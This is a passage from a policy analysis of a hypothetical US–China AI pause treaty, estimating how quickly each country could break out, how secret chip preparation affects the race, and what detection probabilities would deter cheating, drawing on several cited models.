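If China had secretly prepared the chips, site and team, it would have only the training run left to do on the day it left the treaty. It would finish 4.8 months later, while the United States would take 7.3 months in the central case. If the treaty had left chips installed, secret preparation would save China little time, because its best total without it is already 6.1 months. If the treaty had destroyed all declared chips, the same hidden cluster would put China at least 6.5 months ahead. A stricter treaty therefore makes an open breakout take longer but also makes cheating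 more valuable.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries and suggests that inspectors need not catch every violation. In the model's main example, a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret program in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

Some preparation would be legal. Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement with a fixed end date to lapse could use the remaining time to get ready. American companies have more money for this than Chinese ones, so a fixed end date could give them an advantage.

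### Published judgments on the gap

No published study appears to estimate breakout times for both countries. The closest available estimates are of how far China is behind now. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke assumes a gap of about seven months between the two countries' models. RAND expects China to remain at least a close second. None of them covers how fast either country could reassemble its chips, sites and teams after a treaty.

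Gan's model comes closer, although its leader and follower are generic countries and its inputs are assumptions. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start of the pause.

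However, a follower that catches up may not stay ahead. In one version, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the stopped leader. It then slows down because it has nobody to copy and, at equal capability, its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6.
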